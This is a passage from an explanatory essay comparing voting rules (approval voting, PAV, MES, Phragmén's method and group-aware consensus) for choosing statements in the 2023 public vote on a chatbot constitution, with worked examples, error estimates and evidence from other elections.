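4. Repeat until no statement's supporters can afford it.

Supporters of a statement split its price, so each pays less for a popular one, and MES tends to buy popular statements first. People who disagree with those statements pay nothing and keep their money for others. MES also satisfies EJR and runs quickly. Finding the best PAV list is much harder. There are about 10^79 ways to choose 112 of the 275 chatbot statements, so an analyst would normally start from some list and swap statements as long as each swap raises the score by enough. A suitable version of this search keeps the EJR guarantee.

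### Sixty-five voters and thirty-five

In an invented example, 65 voters belong to group A and 35 to group B, and the list has ten places. Each group approves ten statements, none of which the other group approves.

Approval voting gives all ten places to A, because each of A's statements has 65 supporters and each of B's has 35. This fails JR, because B's 35 members exceed n/k, which is 10, and none of them gets a statement they support. Under PAV, A's first statement adds 65 to the score, its second adds 65/2, and so on, while B's add 35, then 35/2, and so on. Seven of the ten largest additions come from A, the smallest of them worth 65/7, or about 9.3, and three come from B. A fourth statement for B would add 35/4, or 8.75, so PAV gives A seven places and B three.

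Now suppose there are ten more statements that everyone approves. Approval voting, PAV and MES all pick those ten. Under MES, each voter pays 0.01 per statement, which uses up exactly their budget of 0.1.

The rules give different results when there are some shared statements but not enough to fill the list. If there are six, all three rules select them, which leaves four places. Under PAV, everyone already has six approved statements, so one more for A adds 65/7 = 9.3 to the score and one more for B adds 35/7 = 5. Even A's fourth extra statement adds 65/10 = 6.5, so A gets all four places. Under MES, each voter has paid 0.06 and has 0.04 left. A's members have 2.6 between them and buy two statements, while B's have 1.4 and buy one. Neither group has enough left for another, so one place stays empty until a further step fills it.

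The table gives the number of places that go to each group's own statements, with A's first. The last two columns show two ways to fill the place that MES leaves empty. One adds the most popular remaining statement. The other uses Edvard Phragmén's method, in which everyone keeps their leftover money and earns more at the same rate until some group can afford a statement.

| Shared statements | Approval voting | PAV | MES before filling | MES, filled by popularity | MES, filled by Phragmén's method |
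|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–0 | 7–3 | 6–3 | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| 2 | 8–0 | 6–2 | 5–2 | 6–2 | 5–3 |
| 4 | 6–0 | 5–1 | 3–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 |
| 6 | 4–0 | 4–0 | 2–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| 8 | 2–0 | 2–0 | 1–0 | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| 10 | 0–0 | 0–0 | 0–0 | 0–0 | 0–0 |

With five or more shared statements, PAV picks none that only B approves, and its list is the same as approval voting's. That list still satisfies EJR, which entitles B to three approved statements. B has six, and they all count under EJR even though A approves them too. MES also counts shared statements toward what B is due, but only the share that B's members paid for. Calling a rule proportional therefore doesn't settle how many places a minority should have for views that only it holds.

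### Fair influence or fair satisfaction

Phragmén objected to this feature of PAV in 1899 because he thought a voting method should not discourage parties from supporting candidates in common. In Peters and Skowron's version of the objection, there are five seats. 3,000 voters approve four candidates from their own party, 1,000 approve four from theirs, and everyone approves one further candidate. Phragmén's method elects the shared candidate, three from the larger party and one from the smaller. PAV elects the shared candidate and gives the larger party all four remaining seats, because its fourth seat adds 3,000/5 = 600 to the score, while a first seat for the smaller party would add only 1,000/2 = 500.

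The same incentive exists in the example with six shared statements. If B's members hid their agreement with those six, PAV would give B three places for its own statements instead of none, because the groups would appear to have nothing in common. A's seven places might well include the six shared statements anyway. Under MES, B would gain less by hiding agreement, going from one place to three. This incentive could not have affected the 2023 votes, because nobody had told the participants about such a rule, but it would be a concern for organizers who announced one in advance.

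PAV has a good defense, though. Peters and Skowron describe six voters choosing 12 of 15 candidates. The first three voters all approve the same three candidates, plus one more each that nobody else approves. The other three voters each approve three candidates that nobody else approves. Phragmén's method gives each half of the electorate six seats. Because the first three voters share some candidates, each of them gets four winners they approve, while each of the others gets only two. PAV gives each of the six voters three.

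Peters and Skowron therefore distinguish two kinds of proportionality. Phragmén's method and MES are meant to give voters equal influence on the list, and PAV is meant to distribute satisfaction fairly. They also prove that no rule can fully achieve the first kind if it depends only on how many selected candidates each voter approves.

For a constitution, the choice probably depends on the purpose of including each principle. If the aim is a text that everyone can mostly accept, B has little reason to object when it agrees with six of the ten principles. But if B's own statements are about needs that A does not share, such as accessibility for a particular disability, six popular principles about honesty and politeness don't address those needs.

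### Places that nobody can afford

The step that fills MES's empty places can matter as much as MES itself. It determines which group gets the last place in the table's cases with two or eight shared statements. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) studies such steps. If an analyst fills the empty places with statements chosen to reach voters who don't yet have a statement they approve of on the list, the finished list covers at least three quarters as many voters as the best possible list. Filling them by popularity instead gives a guarantee about the total number of approvals, but that guarantee is weak for long lists.

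A small change lets PAV leave places empty too. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) subtracts n/k from the PAV score for each selected statement, so a statement must add at least that much to be worth including. This version keeps a strong form of EJR, and each selected statement's supporters could still fund it from equal budgets. In the 65/35 example, the penalty is 10. With no shared statements, the rule selects six from A and three from B, as MES does before filling. With six shared statements, it selects only those six, because one more for A would add just 9.3. Filling the four empty places by popularity would then give them all to A. If people instead spent the rest of their equal budgets, A would get two and B one, leaving one place empty.

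An empty seat is awkward in a parliament but does little harm in a constitution, which could be shorter. A reanalysis could reasonably report both the list the rule selects on its own and the list after the empty seats are filled.

### Approval voting on real Polis votes

Halpern and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using votes from 13 Polis conversations with 31 to 1,719 statements each. Most of the votes were missing, so they used matrix factorization to predict the missing ones and treated the completed matrix as true. They then removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because these made fair representation trivial, and chose lists of 5, 7 and 10 statements for each conversation, which gave 39 test problems.

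Checking directly whether a list satisfies EJR can take impractically long. Halpern and colleagues instead used a simple certificate, which asks how much the PAV score would rise if the list had one extra place. If no additional statement would raise it by n/k or more, the list satisfies EJR and also gives large groups a good average. They reported the result as a ratio:

α̂ = (n/k) / (largest possible rise in the PAV score)

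A list is certified if its ratio, α̂, is above 1. In the 65/35 example with no shared statements, adding one of B's statements to the 10–0 list would raise the score by 35, so α̂ is 10/35 = 0.29. For the 7–3 list, adding one statement would raise the score by at most 8.75, so α̂ is 1.14. A list of six shared statements and four from A has an α̂ of 1.69, so it is certified even though it includes none of B's own statements.

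Even with the complete matrix, approval voting failed to earn the certificate in 38% of cases, sometimes by a wide margin. Halpern and colleagues were still surprised by how well it did in most cases. Their best practical algorithm, which used only 20 votes from each participant, earned the certificate in 83% of cases and never scored below 0.75.

Another dataset combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for politics in general and one for conservatives. Approval voting chose ten comments with an α̂ of only 0.68. About 60% of voters approved seven or more of them, but about 25% approved at most one. A search based on PAV reduced the share approving at most one to less than 10%, but it also reduced the share approving seven or more to about 40%.

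The true rate of EJR failures under approval voting could be well below 38%, because the certificate is sufficient but not necessary for EJR. Suppose 36 of 100 voters all approve a statement that missed a ten-place list. Each of them also approves exactly one selected statement, with 18 approving one and 18 another. Adding the missing statement would raise the score by 36 × 1/2 = 18, so the list fails the certificate. But EJR requires a second statement only when 20 voters share two, and no 20 of these voters do.

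The result also transfers poorly to the chatbot votes. Every statement in the public constitution had the support of at least 72% of both groups, so the 60% filter would delete all of them, as would the 50% filter that Lindeboom and colleagues used. Halpern and colleagues suggest such a filter may be useful in practice for learning about opinions beyond uncontroversial issues. That is a sensible aim when summarizing a debate, but a constitution needs the uncontroversial rules too.

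### Proportional rules when most people agree

If everyone agreed with about the same number of selected statements, approval voting would always earn the certificate. Suppose each voter approves a share q of the k selected statements. An unselected statement has support p, which is at most q, so adding it would raise the PAV score by pn/(qk + 1), which is less than n/k.

How well a list of popular statements represents everyone depends on whether the same people disagree with each one. If 10% of participants oppose each selected statement, but a different 10% each time, everyone agrees with most of the list. If it is always the same 10%, they agree with nothing on it. Agree rates are the same in both cases, so proportional rules need the whole vote matrix.

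An intermediate case seems more realistic for the 2023 data. Suppose a constitution has 112 places, 902 of the 1,002 participants agree with all of the most popular statements, and the other 100 agree with half of them. These 100 also share some statements that nobody else supports. EJR entitles them to 11 statements they agree with, and the 112 most popular would include about 56. PAV selects the same 112 as approval voting. MES selects 106 popular statements and five that only the 100 support, because these participants spend their budgets on only half of the popular statements and have some left over. It leaves one place empty.

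In this invented case, switching from approval voting to PAV selects the same statements, and switching to MES replaces about one in twenty. The real votes could give a different result, but when agreement is this high, a large change would require a sizable bloc of voters who rejected most of what everyone else liked.

Duplicate statements complicate the use of MES, which charges people separately for "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers", though the organizers later merged the two. A group whose favorite idea appears in five versions could spend its budget on all five and end up with one principle. An analyst should therefore merge similar statements before applying a proportional rule, which requires deciding how to combine their votes. One option is to count someone as approving an idea if they agreed with any version of it, but people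 who saw more versions would have more chances to approve.

### How list length changes the quota

JR protects smaller groups when the list is longer. With 1,002 voters and ten places, the quota n/k is 100.2, so a group needs at least 101 members. With 95 places, one for each idea the organizers counted, the quota is 10.5, so 11 members are enough. With 112 statements, nine are enough.

This may protect small groups less than it seems to, because nearly everyone will agree with something on a long list. Proportional rules are therefore likely to matter more for a short one. If organizers wanted ten principles for a poster, the ten most popular might all be about honesty and respect, while a rule that gave more weight to people who agreed with little on the list could produce quite a different ten.

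The data are also too sparse to support a quota of 11. Only about 14% of participants voted on a typical statement, so a group of 11 would cast one or two votes on it. If two people agree with an unpopular statement, an analyst can't tell whether they belong to a group of 11 or are its only supporters in the country. Testing lists of several lengths and focusing more on groups well above the quota could reduce this problem.

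### Why the missing votes matter more here

Halpern and colleagues prove that incomplete votes are a serious obstacle if organizers decide in advance which statements each participant will see. In their example, the list has room for two statements. Half the voters approve only statement 1, and the other half only statements 2 and 3. JR requires statement 1 to be on the list. But each of the three statements has 50% support, so organizers can't tell them apart without asking some voters about two of them together.

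If the three statements are hidden at random among m statements, most pairs will be uninformative. Suppose the organizers ask about one pair in 18. The chance that they include any of the three useful pairs is at most 3/18 = 1/6. Otherwise they can only guess which two of the three to select, and will include statement 1 two times in three. Their chance of success is therefore at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

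Longer lists can require far more queries. For some list lengths, the number of queries needed for more than a small chance of satisfying JR grows at least as fast as m^11, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the queries needed by at least 2,048 in the long run. This holds however many statements each person votes on, as long as that number stays fixed as m grows.

Organizers can avoid this by choosing the questions as the votes come in. Halpern and colleagues' method shows each new participant the whole current list plus some promising alternatives, and swaps one in when that raises the estimated PAV score. It needs far fewer votes, but each participant must be able to vote on more statements than the list contains. That is easy with a list of ten statements and 20 votes per person, but would not have worked for a constitution of 95 statements when people cast an average of 38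 votes.

In 2023, Polis adapted its questions to earlier votes, so the lower bound does not strictly apply. But its formula prioritized statements that were popular or separated people on the map, and was not designed to show the same person the statements a proportional rule would need to compare. Anyone rerunning the analysis cannot collect the missing votes, so they have to predict them or count them as disapproval.

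Counting blanks as disapproval is riskier for proportional rules than for approval voting. If early and late participants saw separate sets of statements, they would look like two groups with nothing in common in the completed matrix, even if their opinions were identical. PAV and MES would then divide the places between them. An analyst can check for this by comparing the arrival times of each selected statement's supporters and by testing whether the list changes much when predicted votes replace the blanks.

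### Two ways to read a disagree vote

PAV and MES ignore the difference between a pass and a disagree vote. In a constitution with 95 places, 11 people who had spent none of their MES budget could therefore buy a rule that everyone else opposed. In *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 chatbot vote as a case where people can vote against something. They propose two ways to take votes against into account.

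Their main example has 100 voters and ten places:

| | Set 1 (10 candidates) | Set 2 (7 candidates) | Set 3 (10 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | Neutral | Approve | Approve |
| 40 voters | Approve | Disapprove | Neutral |

Approval voting chooses only from sets 2 and 3, and may include all seven candidates that the 40 voters oppose. Net approval chooses the ten candidates in set 3, which the 40 voters neither like nor dislike.

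Under the symmetric reading, keeping out a candidate someone opposes is worth as much to them as including one they support. PAV is easy to extend to this reading by counting both in each voter's total. If the ten candidates in set 3 are chosen, the 60 voters have a total of ten each, and the 40 voters have a total of seven each because the seven candidates they oppose in set 2 are kept out. Replacing one candidate from set 3 with one from set 1 would lose 60/10 = 6 points and gain only 40/8 = 5, because those seven exclusions already count toward the 40 voters' totals. PAV therefore keeps all ten candidates from set 3.

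Under the asymmetric reading, people are entitled to representation whether or not they have blocked anything. Kraiczy and colleagues implement this by adding an "opposition tax" to MES. Only statements with more supporters than opponents are eligible, and each one costs:

price = supporters / (supporters − opponents)

Candidates in sets 1 and 3 have no opponents and cost 1, while those in set 2 cost 60/(60 − 40) = 3. The rule elects six from set 3 and four from set 1. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the rule protects groups of supporters and limits how many candidates a large group of opponents has to accept. They also show that no natural version of PAV can do both.

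The two readings differ even more if the groups in the 65/35 example have no shared statements and disagree with all of each other's:

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PAV, ignoring disagree votes | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| PAV, symmetric reading | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | Three fewer than A | 7, 5, 3 or 1 |
| MES with opposition tax | 3 | 0 | 7 |

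Under the symmetric reading, only A's lead of three matters. Each list in that row gives A its way on 13 of the 20 statements and B its way on seven, exactly in proportion to their sizes, so the lists all tie. With the opposition tax, A's statements cost 65/30 = 2.17 each, so A's total budget of 6.5 buys exactly three. B's statements are not eligible because they have more opponents than supporters.

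Kraiczy and colleagues think the symmetric reading is more natural for collecting opinions, including legislation and the selection of statements, and the asymmetric reading for choosing representatives. The symmetric reading seems right for a constitution, since people have to live with principles they opposed. But it also gives people credit for blocking statements that had no chance of being selected. In a small example from their paper, three voters approve b and oppose a, two voters approve c, and there is one place. Under symmetric PAV, choosing b scores 3 × (1 + 1/2) = 4.5, and choosing c scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. So c wins, although b has more supporters and nobody approved a. If the three voters had not opposed a, b would have won by 3 to 2.

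The chatbot votes contain many statements like *a*. The organizers left out about 163 of the 275, including "AI should be an ordained minister", and under the symmetric reading, voting against any of these would reduce a person's influence on the rest of the list. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest deleting the votes against a statement when it would lose even without them. They show that PAV cannot always do this perfectly, but an approximate version is always possible.

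Neither reading would change much for the popular statements. If 84% of voters agreed with a typical statement, 8% passed and 8% disagreed, its price with the opposition tax would be 84/76 = 1.11. The tax would matter for divisive statements. One with 55% agreeing and 40% disagreeing would have a price of 55/15 = 3.67.

### Deciding what to allow

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed number of places and study which options a society should consent to when each one has to be defensible by itself. A simple approval threshold is one answer, but it cannot distinguish scattered opponents with mild objections from a united group that considers the option among the worst.

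Their alternative lets a group block an option that all its members disapprove of and rank near the bottom. In the basic version, a group with 35% of the voters can block options in its bottom 35%. A stronger version lets a group of s voters out of n block up to a share s/(n − s) of the options, which is 11% for a tenth of the voters and 54% for a group of 35%. The stronger version also blocks any option that most voters disapprove of.

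The reanalysis tested the rules on 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a majority threshold accepted a response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the basic blocking rule accepted a response that lacked majority approval. The stronger version of the blocking rule did neither in any case.

One advantage of these rules for a constitution is that the votes would determine its length. But the rules need rankings as well as approvals, and Polis votes provide only a crude ranking. In addition, a group can block a statement only if all its members prefer the same large set of alternatives, which the 2023 data can hardly ever show because 86% of the votes are missing.

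## Testing which results survive a change of rule

Rerunning the 2023 votes under several rules will almost certainly produce different lists of statements. But the list would also have changed if the organizers had kept their rule and recruited a different 1,002 people. Anyone reanalyzing the votes therefore needs to know how much the list varies by chance before attributing a change to the rule.

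### The margin of error on a score

A typical statement had about 139 votes. If the two groups voted in proportion to their sizes in the released picture, about 90 of these came from group A and 49 from group B. Suppose that 85% of each group's voters agreed. The standard error of a share p based on n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

- group A: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90) = 0.038
- group B: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) = 0.051

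GAC multiplies the two shares, so its standard error is approximately:

√((0.85 × 0.038)² + (0.85 × 0.051)²) = 0.054

Smoothing reduces the standard error slightly, to about 0.05. The usual 95% margin is two standard errors, so a statement that scored 0.72 could plausibly have a true score between 0.62 and 0.82.

The median statement scored 0.70, and the cutoff for the organizers' list was 0.723. The difference is less than half a standard error, so the votes are not enough to establish that a statement at the cutoff had broader support than the median one. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would score above 0.723 about a third of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 20 times as many votes on each statement, or around 20,000 participants voting at the same rate.

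This calculation assumes that each statement's voters were a random sample and that the group labels are correct, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. It also treats the participants as a sample of a wider public. If the aim is only to estimate what these 1,002 people thought, the error is about 7% smaller, because 14% of them voted on a typical statement.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the list could change by chance. If the organizers selected about 112 statements, the selected statements averaged about 5 per 0.01 of GAC between the cutoff and the highest score, 0.96. Just below the cutoff, there were about 11 statements per 0.01. With a standard error of 0.05, repeating the vote with new participants would replace about 13 of the 112 statements at the lower density and about 32 at the higher one, even if the rule and public opinion stayed the same.

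Switching from GAC to the plain agree rate would often change a statement's score by less than this sampling error. The agree rate gives group A about 65% of the weight instead of about half. If support is 10 percentage points higher in A than in B, the agree rate is 1.5 points above the simple average of the two groups. The agree rate's standard error is about 3 points, so the groups would have to differ by roughly 20 points for the change of rule to shift the score by one standard error.

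However, chance raises some statements and lowers others regardless of their content, while the agree rate consistently favors statements that group A likes more than group B does.

### Comparing the lists

Every rule in the comparison should select the same number of statements. Otherwise a permissive rule, such as a majority threshold, would keep the original statements just because it accepts more statements.

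With the length fixed, the simplest measure is the overlap, the number of statements that two lists share. Two lists of 112 drawn at random from 275 statements would share about 46, or 41%, so an overlap of 60% would be quite low. Reporting the number of statements replaced as well makes the comparison clearer.

A rank correlation compares the whole order. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, use the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. A tie counts as half a disagreement, since otherwise a rule that tied everything would appear perfectly consistent. The 275 statements form 37,675 pairs, and the distance converts to a correlation as follows:

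tau = 1 − 2 × distance / number of pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The constitution can change even when tau is high. Swapping the ten statements just above the cutoff with the ten just below it reverses only 100 pairs, so tau is 0.995, but ten of the selected statements have been replaced. Reversing the order of the top 112 statements lowers tau to 0.67 and leaves the selection unchanged. Overlap is therefore the more important measure for a constitution.

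A reanalyst can measure the effect of chance with the bootstrap, which *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) describes for voting data. The bootstrap creates a new dataset of the same size by drawing from the original with repetition, so some entries appear several times and others not at all. For the 2023 data, each draw should be a participant with all their votes, because one person's votes are related to each other. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each statement makes the list.

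*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) used a similar method on proposals from the French and Brazilian presidential elections, drawing a random half of the data 30 times to estimate confidence intervals for the scores. Thirty draws are enough to estimate a rough margin of error for a score, but too few to estimate reliably how often a statement is selected. A statement selected in half the draws would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 draws and 3 points with 1,000.

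The reanalyst should run all the rules on the same resamples. If GAC and the agree rate differed by eight statements in a typical resample, while two resamples differed by 25 under GAC alone, the choice of rule would matter less than who happened to take part. Rules that use groups are worth running twice, once with the released labels and once with new clusters in each resample, to separate uncertainty about the votes from uncertainty about the groups.

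Berker and colleagues use stability to choose the rule. Their method randomly splits the voters into two halves, applies each rule under consideration to both, and picks the rule whose two results differ least on average. They point to peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In both 2014 and 2021, two panels there judged the same papers and disagreed on more than half of those accepted.

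A stable rule can still be unfair. A rule that returned the same list however people voted would be perfectly stable, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all items alike. Even among those, the agree rate would probably be slightly more stable than GAC on the 2023 data, partly because GAC relies more on the 49 votes from group B. Slightly greater stability seems a poor reason to give group B less influence.

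### Trying every defensible combination

The rule is only one of the choices in a rerun, so a reanalyst should also vary the groups and the treatment of missing votes. A reasonable set might include:

- the agree rate and net approval, each with three treatments of missing votes (6 lists)
- GAC and lowest group agreement, each with four ways of forming groups and the same three treatments (24 lists)
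- PAV and MES, each with blanks as disapproval and with predicted votes (4 lists)

The share of these 34 lists that include a statement is a useful summary, but it depends on how many versions of each rule the analyst tries. A statement that only GAC and lowest agreement selected would be on 24 of the 34 lists, or 71%, even though four of the six rules did not select it. Averaging within each rule first gives 33%, which is more informative.

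Neither figure is the probability that the statement belongs in the constitution. The analyst should choose the combinations before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily find reasons to exclude an inconvenient one.

### Which chatbot statements would probably survive

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a reanalysis of these votes, and Huang and colleagues' paper does not give a score for each statement. The classification below is therefore inferred from the published figures and wording, and anyone with the released votes can check it.

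| Type of statement | Signs in the votes | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under almost any rule | GAC above about 0.85 | Honesty, avoiding harm, impartiality |
| Near the cutoff | GAC between about 0.6 and 0.85, with similar support in both groups | Unknown, but possibly some principles that come from a single statement |
| Divided between the groups | GAC well below the square of the overall agree rate | The collective good and individual liberty |

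The boundary of 0.85 comes from the sizes of the groups. A statement with that GAC must have an overall agree rate of at least 90% and at least 85% support in each group, which is enough to keep it on a list of 112 chosen by either agree rate or lowest group agreement. Such a statement is also more than two standard errors above the cutoff. If all the participants removed in the cleaning belonged to group B, the boundary would be about 0.89. Proportional rules don't guarantee that statements this popular are selected, but they would usually select them too.

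Even without the scores, some ideas look likely to survive a change of rule because so many selected statements expressed them. The change might remove some of those statements, but probably not all of them. Twelve were about honesty and accuracy, including "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie". If each had an even chance of being selected in a repeat of the vote, and these chances were independent, the probability of all twelve failing would be 1 in 4,096. Ten selected statements were about objectivity or lack of bias, and nine were about the relationship between humans and AI, including several against AI controlling people.

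A principle that comes from one statement depends on that statement's score alone. This seems to be true of the constitution's preferences for responses that are "more convenient", "least scary", "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable". Their scores may have been anywhere from just above the cutoff to very high.

These principles can still affect the model. When Huang and colleagues asked both models for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the original constitution told one, while the model trained on the public constitution declined. They relate this difference to the principle about being least scary. If that principle was near the cutoff, the difference could have depended on which participants happened to vote on one statement.

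The best candidates for statements that divided voters are the seed statements supplied by the organizers, who labeled eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. None of these eight is in the constitution, compared with nine of the other 13. The eight include the statements about the collective good and individual liberty, as well as ones about marginalized communities, historical injustices, free speech, democracy, conspiracy theories and non-Western perspectives. Huang and colleagues explain only why the first two failed, and some of the other six may have been unpopular rather than divisive.

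Only some changes of rule would affect even the opposed pair. Each statement would need about 82% support to be among the 112 most popular. If the same people voted on both, at least 64% would have to agree with both, so a plain top-k count is very unlikely to include the pair. A majority threshold could include both, and a proportional rule might select one if its supporters agreed with little else on the list.

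Statements with little support in either group, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", would stay out under almost any rule.

### Duplicates and list length

Similar statements can distort a list under any rule. Suppose four versions of a statement about honesty have agree rates of 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%, followed by statements about privacy (91%), accessibility (90%), bullying (89%) and creativity (88%). The five most popular statements cover only two ideas, honesty and privacy. Merging the four versions first would bring accessibility, bullying and creativity into the top five.

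The organizers limited this problem by counting ideas instead of statements, so a repeated idea did not take another of the 95 places. But they selected statements before merging them, so an idea with several versions had several chances to reach the cutoff. A single statement with a true GAC of 0.70 would reach the cutoff by luck about a third of the time. If an idea had five such versions with independent errors, at least one would reach it 87% of the time.

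Merging similar statements before scoring would remove this advantage and make the scores more precise. Twelve versions of an idea would together have about 1,670 votes, which would reduce the standard error from about 0.05 to 0.015, or to somewhat above 0.015 because some people voted on several versions. But it is hard to decide which statements mean the same thing. One analyst might treat "AI should have no bias" and "AI should always present both sides" as duplicates, while another might think they conflict in some cases, such as when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side.

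The organizers also left some near-duplicates when they merged the statements into 75 principles. The principles include choosing a response that indicates "a knowledge of boundaries" and choosing one that "most respects personal boundaries". They also include choosing the most respectful response and choosing the one that treats humans with respect and dignity. Other people could reasonably have merged the statements into 65 or 85 principles.

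List length may matter more than any of the factors above. The table compares several choices, based on an estimate that the organizers selected 112 statements. The figures are rough, except for the simple differences in length.

| Choice | Effect on the 112 statements |
|---|---|
| Repeat the vote with new participants | 13–32 replaced |
| Stop at 95 statements instead of 95 ideas | 17 removed |
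| Stop at 58 statements, the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution | 54 removed |
| Accept the higher-scoring half of all statements | About 26 added |
| Accept every statement with a majority | At least 26 added, perhaps about 120 |
| Use MES instead of approval voting, in the invented case with 100 frequent dissenters | 6 removed, 5 added |

Stopping at 58 statements would remove almost half the list, probably more than most changes of scoring rule would. However, it would remove the lowest-scoring statements and leave the others in the same order, while a new scoring rule could bring in statements that the organizers rejected. Organizers who care most about a few central principles may therefore be less affected by the shorter list than they would expect from the number of statements removed.

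Moderation, which no recount can undo, had already removed 852 statements.

Results can also depend on how a model applies the finished principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) kept a list of principles fixed and compared several ways of using it to choose between two responses. In one, a language model read the whole list and decided. Another counted each principle as a vote and went with the majority. A third gave priority to the most accurate principle that applied. The researchers treat disagreement between these methods as a measure of how much the written principles leave open.

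### Rules compared on other votes

The largest comparison of proportional rules on real votes uses elections from Polkadot, a blockchain that holds daily elections to choose the participants who add new blocks to its records. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023) collected 496 of these elections, each with about 1,000 candidates and between 18,202 and 48,025 voters, and reran them all under six rules with 300 places to fill.

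| Rules compared | Average number of the 300 places that differ |
|---|---|
| Approval voting and a step-by-step version of PAV | 36 |
| Approval voting and MES | 38 |
| The step-by-step version of PAV and MES | 12 |
| Phragmén's method and MES | 5 |

No two rules ever differed on more than 51 places, or 17%. The choice among proportional rules made little difference, but switching from approval voting to any of them replaced about one place in eight, more than the average of 13 to 15 places that changed from one election to the next.

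These few places mattered because approval voting failed justified representation in every election, while the four proportional rules always satisfied it. Under approval voting, an average of 28 unselected candidates had supporters who were numerous enough to deserve a representative but had none. A high overlap between selections can thus hide the complete exclusion of some groups, so a rerun should also report how many selected statements the least satisfied participants agree with.

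One place in eight would be about 14 statements on a list of 112, but there is no strong reason to expect the same proportion in the 2023 chatbot vote. Votes on Polkadot count in proportion to the tokens people hold, and the 31 largest voters usually had more than half the weight. Many of them supported separate sets of candidates, often from their own companies. They were much more divided than the chatbot participants, which suggests that the rules would produce more similar results in the chatbot vote. But so many chatbot statements scored close to the cutoff that even a small change in the scores could replace several.

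Evidence from American elections is more about who benefits from each rule. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) compared choosing the most popular option for each decision with rules meant to give every group a fair share of the decisions. They used anonymized ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, which show how each person voted on every office and ballot measure. The data for Shasta County, California, cover 41 districts with an average of 32 decisions and 1,682 voters.

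PAV distributed satisfaction more equally and raised it for voters at the 25th percentile, while the average voter agreed with almost as many decisions as before. Chandak and colleagues did not report how many decisions changed. The result suggests that a proportional rule need not leave the majority much worse off. However, these voters mostly chose between candidates for the same office, whereas a constitution can include many compatible statements.

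An older experiment found no clear effect of the rule. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model wrote 16 possible consensus statements, and a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The researchers then picked a statement by one of three rules: the highest average agreement, the highest minimum, or the highest product, which is similar to GAC.

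If the choice of rule had mattered, each rule should have done best by its own standard when people rated the statements, but none did. In the only comparison with a difference too large to explain easily by chance, the statement chosen for its average rating had a higher minimum rating than the one chosen for its minimum. The researchers suggest that statements with a high average tended to please the least satisfied person too. Errors in the predicted ratings may also have hidden real differences, and both models are very old by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what a comparison would find today.

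More recent work does find differences between rules. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared rules for choosing a common-ground statement by measuring how easily a group of voters could justify vetoing the winner. The Borda count did better than instant runoff, plurality voting and Schulze's method, which compares options in pairs, and slightly better than methods that let a language model write a new statement.

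People may also notice the difference between rules. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample several summaries of a consultation. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a social choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

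## What a rerun can and cannot show

A rerun can show only which list of statements a rule selects, given the votes, the available statements, the opinion groups and the treatment of blanks. Anyone with the same data and code can check this result, and it holds whatever the participants had in mind when they voted.

A rerun can show only whether a statement's selection depends on the aggregation rule, but that is still useful. If a statement makes the list under every reasonable rule, the organizers' choice of group-aware consensus (GAC) does not explain why it is in the constitution. If it makes the list only under GAC, then "the public chose this principle" leaves out the important fact that the result also depended on the organizers' choice of rule. Gelauff recommends that organizers reanalyze their own votes after a consultation closes and make their priorities explicit, because the groups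 Polis reports are only the last state of its calculations.

The votes in a rerun do not contain the evidence needed to conclude what the public wanted, which rule is fairest or how a chatbot would have behaved, though readers will probably want to draw these larger conclusions.

### Would people have voted the same way?

Suppose that a proportional rule replaces ten of the selected statements. The rerun then shows directly how the constitution would have differed if the organizers had collected the same votes and switched rules afterward, at least up to the point where people merged and reworded the statements. It cannot show what constitution Americans would have written if the organizers had designed the whole consultation around a proportional rule, because participants might then have cast different votes on different statements.

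One reply is that the participants probably did not know the rule, so it could not have influenced them. The instructions that Huang and colleagues reproduce said that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but not how the organizers would count the votes. Participants could also open a list of frequently asked questions, which may have said more. Even someone who knew the rule would have found it hard to exploit, since they could not be sure which group Polis would put them in. Most people therefore probably gave their honest opinions and would have voted the same way if the organizers had switched rules without telling them.

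Even honest votes depend on the question. Because the instructions set no limit on the number of principles, participants could agree with one statement without giving up another. A participant who cast 38 votes and agreed at the typical rate of about 84% would have agreed with 32 statements. If the instructions had said that only ten principles would make the final list, the same person might have agreed only with the few they cared about most. A rerun that selects ten statements from the 2023 votes has to use answers to a less demanding question.

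Experiments on other kinds of voting suggest that the ballot format can affect the outcome. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal had 1,800 people vote on how to spend a public budget, using several ballot formats. When votes were counted with a greedy method, which funds projects one at a time in order of support, the outcome depended heavily on the format. A rerun cannot show this effect because it can change the counting rule but not the ballot.

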